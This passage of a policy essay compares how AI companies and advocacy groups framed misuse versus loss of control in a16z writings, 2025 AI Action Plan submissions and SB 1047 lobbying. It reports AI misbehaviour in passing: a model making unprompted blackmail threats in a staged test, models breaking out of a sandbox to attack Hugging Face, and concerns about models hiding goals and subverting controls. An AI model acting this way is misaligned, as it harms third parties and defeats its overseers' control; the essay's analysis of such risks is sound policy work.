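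If Andreessen is right, companies talk about rogue AI to get regulation that favours them, and the people who stress misuse are the honest ones. Some critics suspect nearly the opposite, that the industry stresses misuse out of self-interest. Both suspicions could be true of different companies, and neither shows whether AI systems can escape control. Andreessen wrote that it was not enough to attack people's motives.

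### Microsoft joins in, and the claim softens

Brad Smith, who had asked the Senate for licensing and safety brakes in 2023, signed a joint statement on November 1, 2024 with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The statement, *AI for startups* (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024), said that laws to reduce harm from AI "should focus on the risk of bad actors misusing AI". The signatories wanted new regulation only where its benefits outweighed its costs, including the cost of paperwork for start-ups.

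The statement does not mention licensing, safety brakes or loss of control. Much of it concerns open-source software, public data, government investment and a "right to learn", under which copyright would not stop machines from learning from published facts. The two companies acknowledged that they might not agree on everything, so Smith may still have supported safety brakes. Misuse was the only AI danger that all the signatories agreed to include.

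A month later Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm, made a more cautious version of the argument. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, wanted new policy only for "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that a technology introduces and existing policy cannot handle, such as computer worms on the early internet. He thought that the marginal risks of AI were still hypothetical, and he listed warnings that had not come true. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and others had predicted that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election. Unlike Andreessen, who had argued that machines could not turn on people, Casado asked for evidence first, which leaves open the possibility that evidence will arrive.

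In January 2025 Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at the firm, turned the argument into advice for legislators in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He argued that lawmakers punish a person who hurts someone with a hammer but do not regulate the making of hammers separately. They had also applied the law to people who used the internet and email rather than to the basic protocols. He wanted technical training for prosecutors, better coordination between agencies, and new laws only where evidence showed a gap. That year a16z made the same case in its submission on the White House's AI Action Plan.

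Perault's examples of misuse were fraud, civil rights violations and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Enforcement after the fact works best in cases like these, where there is a culprit to find and a surviving victim to compensate.

### Harms that punishment cannot reach

An AI agent might do harm that nobody asked for while carrying out a harmless task.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes that courts presume users liable for outputs they prompted. A victim could overcome this presumption when the developer is clearly responsible, for instance because it designed the product to do wrong. The rule suits fraud but is poorly suited to an AI agent's unexpected break-in, because neither the user nor the developer may have intended any wrong.

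Existing law would still offer some recourse, since the guide leaves negligence suits in place. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI was running the models itself, so a defender of use-based rules could call the test a use of AI and OpenAI the user. But "use" would then include what a developer does in its own laboratory, leaving little difference between regulating uses and regulating development.

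The *AI Liability Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, examines three approaches to harm done by AI agents, according to D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI*. They are ordinary lawsuits, immunity for companies that take governance measures in advance, and a no-fault scheme that pays victims without first deciding who was to blame. Only the no-fault scheme avoids the problem of identifying who was at fault, although it may do little to prevent the harm.

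Penalties also have an upper limit. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend far too little on prevention. a16z would lower that limit by capping damages, barring claims made long after a product's release and charging each defendant only for its own share of the fault. Those measures would protect small developers from ruin over ordinary accidents but weaken the incentive to prevent the worst ones.

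A prison sentence does not deter a terrorist who expects to die or a hacker whose government protects him. Andreessen accepted that preventing crimes should come before prosecuting them, and he proposed defensive AI as the way to prevent them. His firm, a16z, went further in a later paper, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, saying that AI adds no net new risk in cyberattacks because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. That is true only if defenders adopt the tools as fast as attackers do, and the firm complains in the same passage that outdated rules keep banks from doing so. The balance looks worse in biology, because software can be patched in days, but a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute.

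### Safeguards against misuse come from developers

Preventing misuse also depends heavily on how developers build and run their models. Anthropic could ban the North Korean operators because it ran the model and could see what they were doing. In the tests Clark described to Congress, DeepSeek's model refused far fewer questions about biological weapons than Claude did. Making such weapons is illegal whichever model a person consults, so the difference came from the developers' choices.

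The a16z guide concedes that developers and the companies that deploy AI are "certainly better positioned than users" to change a model's design, but argues that heavy liability would make them change too much. It gives the example of an application that refuses to produce illegal content by default but produces it after repeated manipulation. To reduce the risk to almost nothing, the provider might have to refuse whole categories of questions or give only generic answers, and honest users would lose a useful tool.

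That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't show that developers should have no duties. Montgomery had told the senators that rules should target whoever is best equipped to fix the problem. For biological weapons, that is often the developer.

### Small firms and open-weight models

The firm's main practical objection to such duties is that small companies lack the resources to comply. Perault wrote that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law and a start-up can't. In ITIF's *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault* (2025), a podcast from a Washington technology think tank, he said that some start-ups found it hard to staff even a call with one of their investors. Similar complaints appeared in letters against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. If only a few large companies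 can comply, consumers will have fewer models to choose from, and the rules will have unintentionally created the cartel Andreessen described.

Legislators can exempt small developers by setting a threshold, such as a minimum training cost. Guido Appenzeller, speaking in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, called such a law "a time bomb". Costs and computing power change quickly in AI, so a fixed number soon catches the wrong companies. Perault preferred thresholds based on a company's impact and market presence. This argument is about where to set the threshold, and a16z's own roadmap would exempt less powerful models from its proposed disclosure rules.

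Open-weight models are harder to deal with because once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot watch how they use it, ban them or take it back. a16z infers that developers would stop releasing their models if they were liable for strangers' misuse. In the firm's January 2026 podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, its lawyers and investors said that uncertainty about the rules was already discouraging releases, and that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete.

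The fact that a released model cannot be recalled is also a reason to test it before release. The best reply is that an American law does not bind developers abroad, so strict rules at home could leave people using foreign models with weaker safeguards, without reducing the risk of misuse. This reply is weaker for dangers that arise inside a developer's own systems, as they did in the July 2026 tests.

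### Whether AI has goals

Andreessen's statement that AI has no goals combines two claims. The first is that a program has no desires because it is not alive. Experiments cannot easily settle that, and regulators do not need the answer. The second is that a program will not pursue an outcome its owner does not want. That can be tested, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts heavily against it.

In the experiment that Clark described to Congress, Claude made blackmail threats that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Neither case shows a motive that arose without outside influence, because the first was a staged scenario and in the second the models may have been pursuing a hacking task that testers had set.

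But a machine can cause harm without a motive of its own if people give it a goal and it pursues that goal by means they would have forbidden. It doesn't need to have evolved either, because training can also produce a system that pursues the wrong target, like the one that ignored the coin.

The premise has partly held up, since people still own these systems and could stop them in the July 2026 cases. Montgomery's 2023 claim that the systems were "within our control today" was reasonable when she made it, but it gave no reason to expect that later systems would also be controllable.

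The experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed also partly meet Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, though Casado could fairly say that such weak evidence does not yet justify strict rules. But developers hold the models and the records that would settle the question, so a government that waits for evidence without requiring any from developers may wait a long time.

His firm has since become somewhat more open to testing. In its roadmap, a16z suggests that a federal technical office could test AI systems for dangerous abilities, including help with CBRN attacks and "the ability to evade human control". The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* listed national security as one of the plan's three key safety proposals.

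The roadmap would require much less of developers. They would disclose each model's builder, release date, intended uses, languages and licence terms, but not the results of any safety test. The firm does not say whether they would have to give the federal office access to a model before its release.

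## Industry submissions on the 2025 AI Action Plan

In March 2025, Andreessen Horowitz sent the White House its case against regulating model development, in response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for a national AI plan. The largest AI companies and their trade associations replied to the same request within a few weeks. The replies are easier to compare than Senate testimony because all the respondents answered the same notice and senators' questions did not shape their answers.

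### The request and who answered it

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On February 6 they requested public comments by March 15. According to the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The notice suggested 20 topics, with "risks" tenth, and allowed comments on any other AI policy matter. Submissions could be up to 15 pages long.

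A company could therefore write about loss of control, but officials had made clear which arguments they would welcome. The notice said that President Biden's 2023 order on AI had hampered innovation. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) called the plan a first step towards "securing and advancing American AI dominance". Five days after the request, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order, and Google quoted both the order and Vance on its first page.

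The government published 10,068 comments in April 2025, of which only 721 came from organisations. About 93% came from individuals, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Around 95% of the individuals' comments concerned copyright, and many were about artists.

### A study that sorted the comments into six worldviews

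The fullest academic study, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), is a Harvard Kennedy School working paper published in June. It began with a close reading of 45 submissions from 16 large technology companies, 5 smaller ones, 4 venture capital bodies, 6 industry associations, 3 companies outside technology, and 11 universities, think tanks and advocacy groups.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, then classified every comment as Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society and assigned it up to two of six "worldviews". Accelerationists want speed and little regulation. Responsible AI advocates want fairness and transparency, and open AI innovators want shared models and data. Public interest advocates put people's rights first, while national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset. Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks. The model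 discarded 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or too vague. That left 9,583, of which 16 were from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

Carvão and colleagues concluded that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry's submissions, with Anthropic a notable exception. They described OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the venture firms as accelerationists, and Microsoft and IBM as responsible AI advocates, who favored documentation and voluntary standards but did not want strict oversight.

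This is decent evidence that companies wrote little about catastrophic danger of any kind. It can't show whether they favoured misuse over loss of control, because a company that warned about an engineered plague would get the same safety label as one that warned about rogue AI. Warnings about misuse could also end up under another heading. The instructions gave "cyberwarfare", "adversary" and "emerging threats" as typical phrases of a national security hawk, and told the model to choose that label whenever a comment stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked about that leadership, so a warning about bioterrorism in the language of national security could easily have received the hawk label instead of the safety one. The second label reduces this problem, and the researchers placed Anthropic in both camps. They also listed Intel as a safety advocate,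 mainly because it recommended chip features that keep data secure, which has little to do with catastrophe.

The groupings are also a problem. The model classified every trade association as civil society, which put the US Chamber of Commerce and BSA in the same group as civil rights organisations and thousands of individuals angry about copyright. The Big Tech group included Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin. Only six of its 16 members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so the group's average is a poor guide to the views of the companies that train the most capable models.

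Some of the sorting will also be wrong. In an early trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of worldviews, and the researchers then revised their instructions. Two models can also agree on the same mistake. The close reading has small errors too. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic (2025) wrote "significantly harm the entire export control regime". They also present Anthropic as asking for mandatory tests, but Anthropic wrote that the government should require tests if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first had to become able to gather such evidence.

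IFP sorted the organisations more usefully, with separate groups for frontier developers and industry associations. It extracted 4,784 recommendations, again with the help of AI. Frontier developers tended to concentrate on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation and to avoid ethics, civil rights and "evidence of risks". Industry associations leaned towards infrastructure and deregulation. But "evidence of risks" includes testing, incident reporting and research into how models work, whatever the danger, so only the submissions themselves can show which dangers the companies had in mind. "Avoid" must also be relative, since Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum all asked the government to test models.

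### Misuse in the developers' submissions

The three-page submission from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) is the closest thing to a common position of the frontier developers. The Forum wrote that its efforts "focus primarily on" CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats and advanced cyber threats. Its three programmes of work covered model security, hacking and biology. It wanted the government to fund the science of measuring AI systems, build test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and run voluntary tests before and after a model's release. Although "primarily" allows for other work, the submission does not mention loss of control.

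The Forum had a sensible reason for asking about weapons. Companies cannot properly test for CBRN threats alone, because the government holds intelligence on them that exists nowhere else. Google made a similar point. The government has no comparable secret information about how AI models behave when people try to supervise them, and companies know more about that than officials do. This difference explains the tests the companies asked for, but it explains their silence on loss of control less well, since officials were asking what national AI policy as a whole should contain.

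Anthropic covered misuse most thoroughly. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" at helping with parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to keep its AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, and wanted classified computing facilities for more government testing. It also wanted intelligence agencies to share warnings with AI companies, because foreign states would try to steal the models.

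Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) acknowledged that bad actors could misuse AI, but in the next sentence criticized policymakers for paying "disproportionate attention to the risks". Several pages later, it asked the government to improve its ability to evaluate frontier models in national security, CBRN and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's 15-page submission gives misuse even less space. OpenAI (2025) asked the government to give companies tools and classified intelligence to reduce national security risks that frontier models make worse ("e.g., cyber, CBRN"). It also complained that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain identity fraud and the theft of intellectual property, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. Its concern throughout was that China, which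 it said was determined to overtake America by 2030, might succeed. OpenAI put competition first and mentioned misuse in passing, so "misuse over loss of control" describes its submission poorly.

### "Control", "alignment" and "autonomy"

A search of these four submissions for three words that people use when they discuss loss of control gives an almost empty result.

OpenAI used the word "control" often in its submission, mostly in "export controls". It also used the word for governments controlling their citizens, companies controlling data centres, and security measures, but never for people controlling an AI system. Google used it for export rules and for who decides how customers use a model. The Forum did not use it.

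In all four submissions, "alignment" and related words describe countries, industries, standards or laws, never the aims of an AI system. OpenAI, for instance, wanted as much of the world as possible to be "aligned to democratic values".

None of the four submissions contains the word "autonomy". Anthropic's uses "autonomously" twice, both times to describe what "powerful AI" would be able to do. Anthropic expected such systems as early as late 2026 or 2027, and said they would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone on a task for days or weeks, operate a computer and control laboratory equipment.

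The only passage about controlling AI systems also comes from Anthropic, which asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security requirements might be needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". This is the last of eight requests in a part of the submission about protecting laboratories from theft. In the next paragraph, Anthropic says the measures will make it harder for bad actors to steal American technology. The passage may therefore be as much about preventing the theft of models as about keeping them under control.

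When Amodei testified in 2023, he put the danger from highly autonomous systems last because it was the furthest off. By March 2025, Anthropic was telling the White House to expect roughly that kind of system within two years, but its submission gave the danger at most half a sentence. Such a brief mention is hard to defend given the company's own forecast. Clark described the blackmail experiment to a House committee three months later, so Anthropic was not avoiding the subject everywhere. It seems to have judged that this White House would not want to read about it.

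Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, took a similar view. It compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with AI risk as the pill and national security as the peanut butter. It also reported that the word "safety" appeared only once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions. That is right for Google, but OpenAI used the word three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a sentence about promoting American companies' interests abroad.

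A charitable explanation for Anthropic's emphasis on misuse is that officials who agreed to test for biological weapons would gain staff, computers and legal powers that could later be used to test for loss of control. This is plausible, but officials who have only read about terrorists and Chinese spies may design tests that would miss a model working against its own developer.

### Who would pay for misuse

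These companies named misuse as the danger but did not accept responsibility for it. Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. It also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer interpreted this to mean that Google did not want to be liable if somebody used one of its future models to create a new pathogen.

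Google's general principle is fair, but it does not support the exemption. When a business builds a product on a Google model, Google often can't see what the product's users are doing. Yet Google alone decides how the model is trained and which requests it learns to refuse. Under the principle, Google would be responsible for those choices, even when a criminal exploits them. A developer would also be responsible for harm its model causes in internal tests, because it controls every step of them.

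OpenAI proposed protecting companies from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily shared information with the federal government and let it test their models. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and named California's SB 1047 as an example of the kind of state law it wanted Congress to override, although the governor had vetoed that bill six months earlier. The total makes the burden look heavier than it was, because, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out, some of the state bills put no requirements on private companies.

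Google also asked for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It called the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and wanted a national framework focused on security. Stressing misuse supports this argument, because state governments have no classified knowledge of nerve agents and it makes sense to leave weapons tests to the federal government. Loss of control supports it less, because California does not need security clearances to ask a company how it contains its experiments.

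Still, some submissions argued for preemption on grounds other than weapons. BSA warned that separate rules from every federal agency and all 50 states would "confuse and inhibit" developers and their customers, and wanted one harmonised standard. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, wanted the same for start-ups with little money for lawyers.

Anthropic accepted the most government oversight. It was willing to see tests become mandatory once the evidence justified them, and it wanted companies to tell the government more about how they develop, test and secure their models. But it discussed ways to "encourage" disclosure and did not propose a law.

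### Submissions with little about danger

The venture firms were the most hostile to new rules. In its published summary of its submission, a16z repeated its case for enforcing existing law against people who misuse AI, and asked the government not to burden developers with rules based on "speculative fear". Carvão and colleagues quote the full text as saying that compliance rules would "not change whether a criminal is held liable" for fraud. That is true, but it does not address the argument for rules that would make the fraud harder to commit. True Ventures, another investor, opposed holding developers liable for harm that others do with their products and asked for a law to limit that liability.

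Meta's submission was mostly about open-weight models, which Meta calls open source. According to Platformer, Meta argued that export controls on such models would take America out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard. Platformer found that the submission never used the word "safety" and left out reports of Chinese researchers building military applications on Meta's Llama model. The second omission matters more because it concerns misuse of Meta's own product by the rival Meta was warning about.

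Microsoft wrote about the need for people to trust AI before they adopt it, and about "emerging threats" from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It recommended that defence and intelligence agencies use American models and Microsoft's own classified cloud. None of the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote mentions the "safety brakes" that Brad Smith had asked the Senate for in 2023. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that 98% of small businesses used some AI tool, and supported export controls if they did not burden American companies too much.

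Submissions from two other companies show how closely the dangers a company named could match its business. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, warned that AI was giving unskilled attackers abilities that only states used to have. IBM, whose customers include banks and hospitals, proposed voluntary impact assessments and bias tests for systems that make a "consequential decision" about a person, according to IAPP. IBM's concern was neither misuse nor loss of control, and Carvão and colleagues found that industry submissions rarely mentioned discrimination.

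The table codes nine industry submissions in the same way as the executives' testimony. The last four rows are based on passages quoted by Carvão and colleagues or Platformer, and the a16z row is based on the firm's summary and similar quotations. For those five, the coding can show that a submission mentioned a danger, but not that it omitted one.

| Submission | Harms named, and their cause | Action asked of government | Danger covered |
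|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Weapons and hacking; caused by users of frontier models | Research funding, voluntary testing | Misuse |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons, hacking, theft of models; caused by hostile states and criminals | Federal testing, export controls, better security | Misuse, with one line on control |
| Google | Misuse by bad actors, national security risks | Voluntary testing, preemption, no developer liability for users' misuse | Misuse, briefly |
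| OpenAI | Chinese victory; weapons and hacking in passing | Preemption, liability protection, infrastructure | Mostly neither, misuse in passing |
| a16z | Fraud and other crimes; caused by users | Enforcement of existing law, a national market for models | Misuse |
| Meta | Chinese control of AI standards | No export controls on open-weight models | Neither |
| Microsoft | Threats from hostile states | Adoption by defence agencies, money for standards | Neither clearly |
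| US Chamber of Commerce | Adversaries' access to technology | Targeted export controls, shared research infrastructure | Neither clearly |
| BSA | Conflicting rules | One national standard | Neither |

Misuse is the main danger in only four rows, and loss of control is the main subject of none. Much of what the industry asked for, such as faster permits for power lines or quicker government purchasing, had nothing to do with a danger from AI. Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

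### METR and ControlAI

Some civil society groups also passed over loss of control and focused on harms that were already happening. Carvão and colleagues quote the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights on wrongful arrests and denied loans, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on how government agencies buy AI. But two other nonprofits that answered the same request made loss of control central to their submissions.

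METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan*, METR asked officials to plan for AI systems that can work independently for long periods and speed up AI research. It also considered it plausible that such systems would end up with unintended or malign goals, hide them, and resist attempts to remove them.

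METR wanted the government to lead the writing of narrow standards for which model abilities developers should measure, and it divided those abilities into two groups. The first group, abilities that directly threaten the public, covers CBRN weapons and hacking, the same list the Frontier Model Forum gave. The second, abilities that make other risks worse, covers long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and "control subversion", which is a model's ability to defeat the measures that keep it under supervision. METR's submission covered both misuse and loss of control in a few lines without dismissing either.

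METR also asked for better information security and internal controls at the leading developers. It proposed that the government prepare stronger steps, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs and outside oversight of safety plans, and use them only if circumstances called for it. Most of this is close to what Anthropic proposed. Naming the problem does not seem to have made METR's proposals much less moderate, though METR also had less to lose than a company hoping for government contracts and favourable rules.

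In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), the campaign group ControlAI estimated that artificial general intelligence might be only two to four years away, a forecast that overlaps with Anthropic's. Anthropic concluded that America had to protect such systems from its enemies, but ControlAI concluded that nobody should build them. Once companies handed AI research over to AI, the group wrote, "no country or company will be in control of what happens next".

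ControlAI wanted an independent regulator with three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. At exactly that speed, it would take a little over three years to reach the training threshold.
- Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need the third, and would have to declare its purpose.

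The regulator could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model. It would forbid superintelligent AI, AI that improves other AI, and any system without a strong case that it would stay predictable and controllable. ControlAI also tried to appeal to the Trump administration by promising to keep "America in control" and inviting Trump to negotiate an international agreement that it said would be the biggest deal in history. Its proposal still had little chance with an administration that had just repealed milder rules, and every large developer would have needed a licence, whether or not its models had shown any dangerous behaviour.

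Some of ControlAI's ideas had come from the industry. In 2023, Altman proposed licences to the Senate, along with a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. OpenAI's 2025 submission contains neither proposal. ControlAI wanted to ban unauthorised replication and "environmental breakout", in which an AI system leaves the environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. A ban on breakouts might have made OpenAI more careful, but the company had not intended the escape and already had a sandbox meant to prevent it. METR's less dramatic requests, for stronger internal controls and for measuring how well models can get around them, come closer to addressing what went wrong.

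## Lobbying on bills and codes that covered both risks

A company that answered the White House's request for ideas could leave out loss of control without taking a position on it. Lobbying on a bill gives better evidence of a company's position, because lobbyists can ask legislators to strike a specific clause. In 2024 and 2025, California, New York and the EU all drafted rules that covered both misuse and AI systems acting on their own. In their public letters, companies and trade associations hardly ever asked lawmakers to remove the loss-of-control wording. They objected to duties on developers, whichever danger those duties addressed, and they won many of those arguments.

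### The harms in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that passed in August covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, along with modified versions that cost more than $10 million to make. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave four kinds of "critical harm":

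- The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, whether a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
- Harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime had a human done it.
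- Other grave harms of comparable severity.

The weapons clause mainly concerns misuse, and the cyberattack clause covers attacks by both criminals and runaway agents. The clause on limited oversight comes closest to loss of control, but it could also apply to a thief who sends an agent to rob banks and can still switch it off. That clause partly answers the problem of intent that troubles lawyers in the Hugging Face case, because its test is whether the same conduct would be a crime if a person had done it.

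Before training began, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including any case of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

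The July 2026 break-ins show how those rules might have worked. The ban on risky use exempted "reasonable evaluation", so it would probably not have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests. The reporting rule had no such exemption and covered a critical failure of technical controls, which fairly describes a leaking sandbox.

The bill's supporters often stressed misuse too. In its findings, the Legislature warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but said nothing specific about a model acting alone. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, quoted an endorsement in which three leading AI experts and a founding figure of internet law wrote that people could misuse AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons. Supporters as well as companies therefore thought it was easier to persuade legislators of the danger of misuse.

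### What the opponents objected to

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener the most detailed criticism of SB 1047 in a letter of August 2. The firm repeated its argument that existing law was enough, citing federal bans on weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those crimes match the misuse harms in the bill. The bill also covered damage done by a model with limited oversight, but the firm cited no law against that and did not ask Wiener to delete the clause. Its deeper complaint was that SB 1047 would introduce regulation "at the developer level", which it said was "effectively non-existent" in the technology industry.

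The firm did oppose the duty that would help most against an uncontrolled model, the duty to be able to shut it down. It called this a "kill switch" and argued against it on grounds of misuse, warning that hackers could exploit one as easily as regulators could, much like a backdoor in encrypted software. The warning makes sense for a hidden switch inside every copy of a model. It makes much less sense for the final bill, which only required a company to be able to stop its own training runs and turn off its own servers.

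Andreessen Horowitz had a reasonable objection to the bill's wording, though. It read the July version as requiring developers to be able to shut down a covered model even after losing control of it, which would be impossible for a model that strangers had downloaded. Wiener said he had never meant the requirement to cover open-source models, and the version that passed limited it to models and copies under the developer's control.

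The firm was less convincing when it again complained that a fixed computing threshold would soon catch many start-ups, because the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size would eventually cost less than that and no longer be covered.

Meta concentrated on open-weight models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". His complaint about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" was broadly true, since nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests. It applies more strongly to loss of control than to weapons, where governments have decades of expertise, but Sherman's quoted remarks don't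 distinguish between the two.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, added a forecast to the open-weight argument. He predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. His prediction appeared in LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, which also quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The bill failed, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway. Passing SB 1047 might have made the American position worse, but the bill plainly wasn't the main cause of the Chinese lead.

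Chamber of Progress made two different arguments. In a letter about competition that spring, Chamber of Progress (2024) asked that any rules "apply fairly across approaches" to building models. In August it joined seven other groups in a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies. They wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse".

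The eight groups then called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical", citing the weapons clause as an example. They said nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. So the groups wanted a law aimed at misuse but denied that the worst misuse was a real concern. Presumably they meant that legislators should punish ordinary misuse. Their position is evidence against the view that the industry always plays up bioweapons to distract from rogue AI.

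The same letter contains the closest thing to an argument against the risk of loss of control. The groups quoted academic research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat. Even if that was right about the models of the time, it was a weak basis for a law about future ones. The argument also assumed that a model must teach itself something to be dangerous, but in 2026 OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox during a test of hacking skills they already had.

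Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in Congress whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, objected more directly to "hypothetical existential risks." Wiener replied that the developers of the most advanced models had themselves acknowledged the risks in his bill. OpenAI cited Lofgren's letter in its own, but only for her warning that companies might leave the state or withhold their models.

### Leaving it to Washington

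OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely and that national security matters belonged to the federal government, and he did not call the risks hypothetical. The only critical harm he named was CBRN weapons, the danger that best suited the case for federal control. He did not mention the bill's clause on limited oversight.

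Kwon also wrote that the balance between open and closed models affects export controls and investment rules, which federal officials are best placed to manage. He was happy for states to deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring. His preference for federal oversight was consistent with Altman's 2023 request to Congress for a licensing agency. Wiener responded that OpenAI did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

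Business associations had been arguing for months that regulation should be left to the federal government. In March, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote in a letter that the issue was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" (CalChamber 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts.

The argument depended on federal rules existing. In 2024 these were mostly voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order, which the Republicans had already promised to repeal. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Two months later, OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal scheme that would override state laws. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that companies that joined would also get easier routes to government contracts. A company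 can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but asking states to defer to a national rule is harder to defend when the company then asks for that rule to be optional.

AI companies took different positions on the bill. A lobbyist told Lovely that Microsoft was officially neutral, though it preferred a national law. Elon Musk's company xAI supported the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, which opposed it, so Anthropic was paying dues to an opponent of the bill while negotiating a compromise.

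### Anthropic's amendments

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It named both dangers, "large-scale misuse" and "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways". It also rejected other companies' comparison of AI to hammers and wrenches. Anthropic wrote that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its product to plan an attack, but that AI developers can train their systems to refuse destructive work and so have a duty to look into how people might misuse them.

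Its main request was for deterrence instead of rules that the state enforced in advance. Companies would design and publish their own safety plans, and a company would share the liability if its poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and that nobody yet knew the best practices, so regulators might lock in bad ones.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill that passed |
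|---|---|
| Act before any harm only over missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Main fines limited to actual harm or imminent threats, but the Attorney General could seek court orders earlier |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency and a new board |
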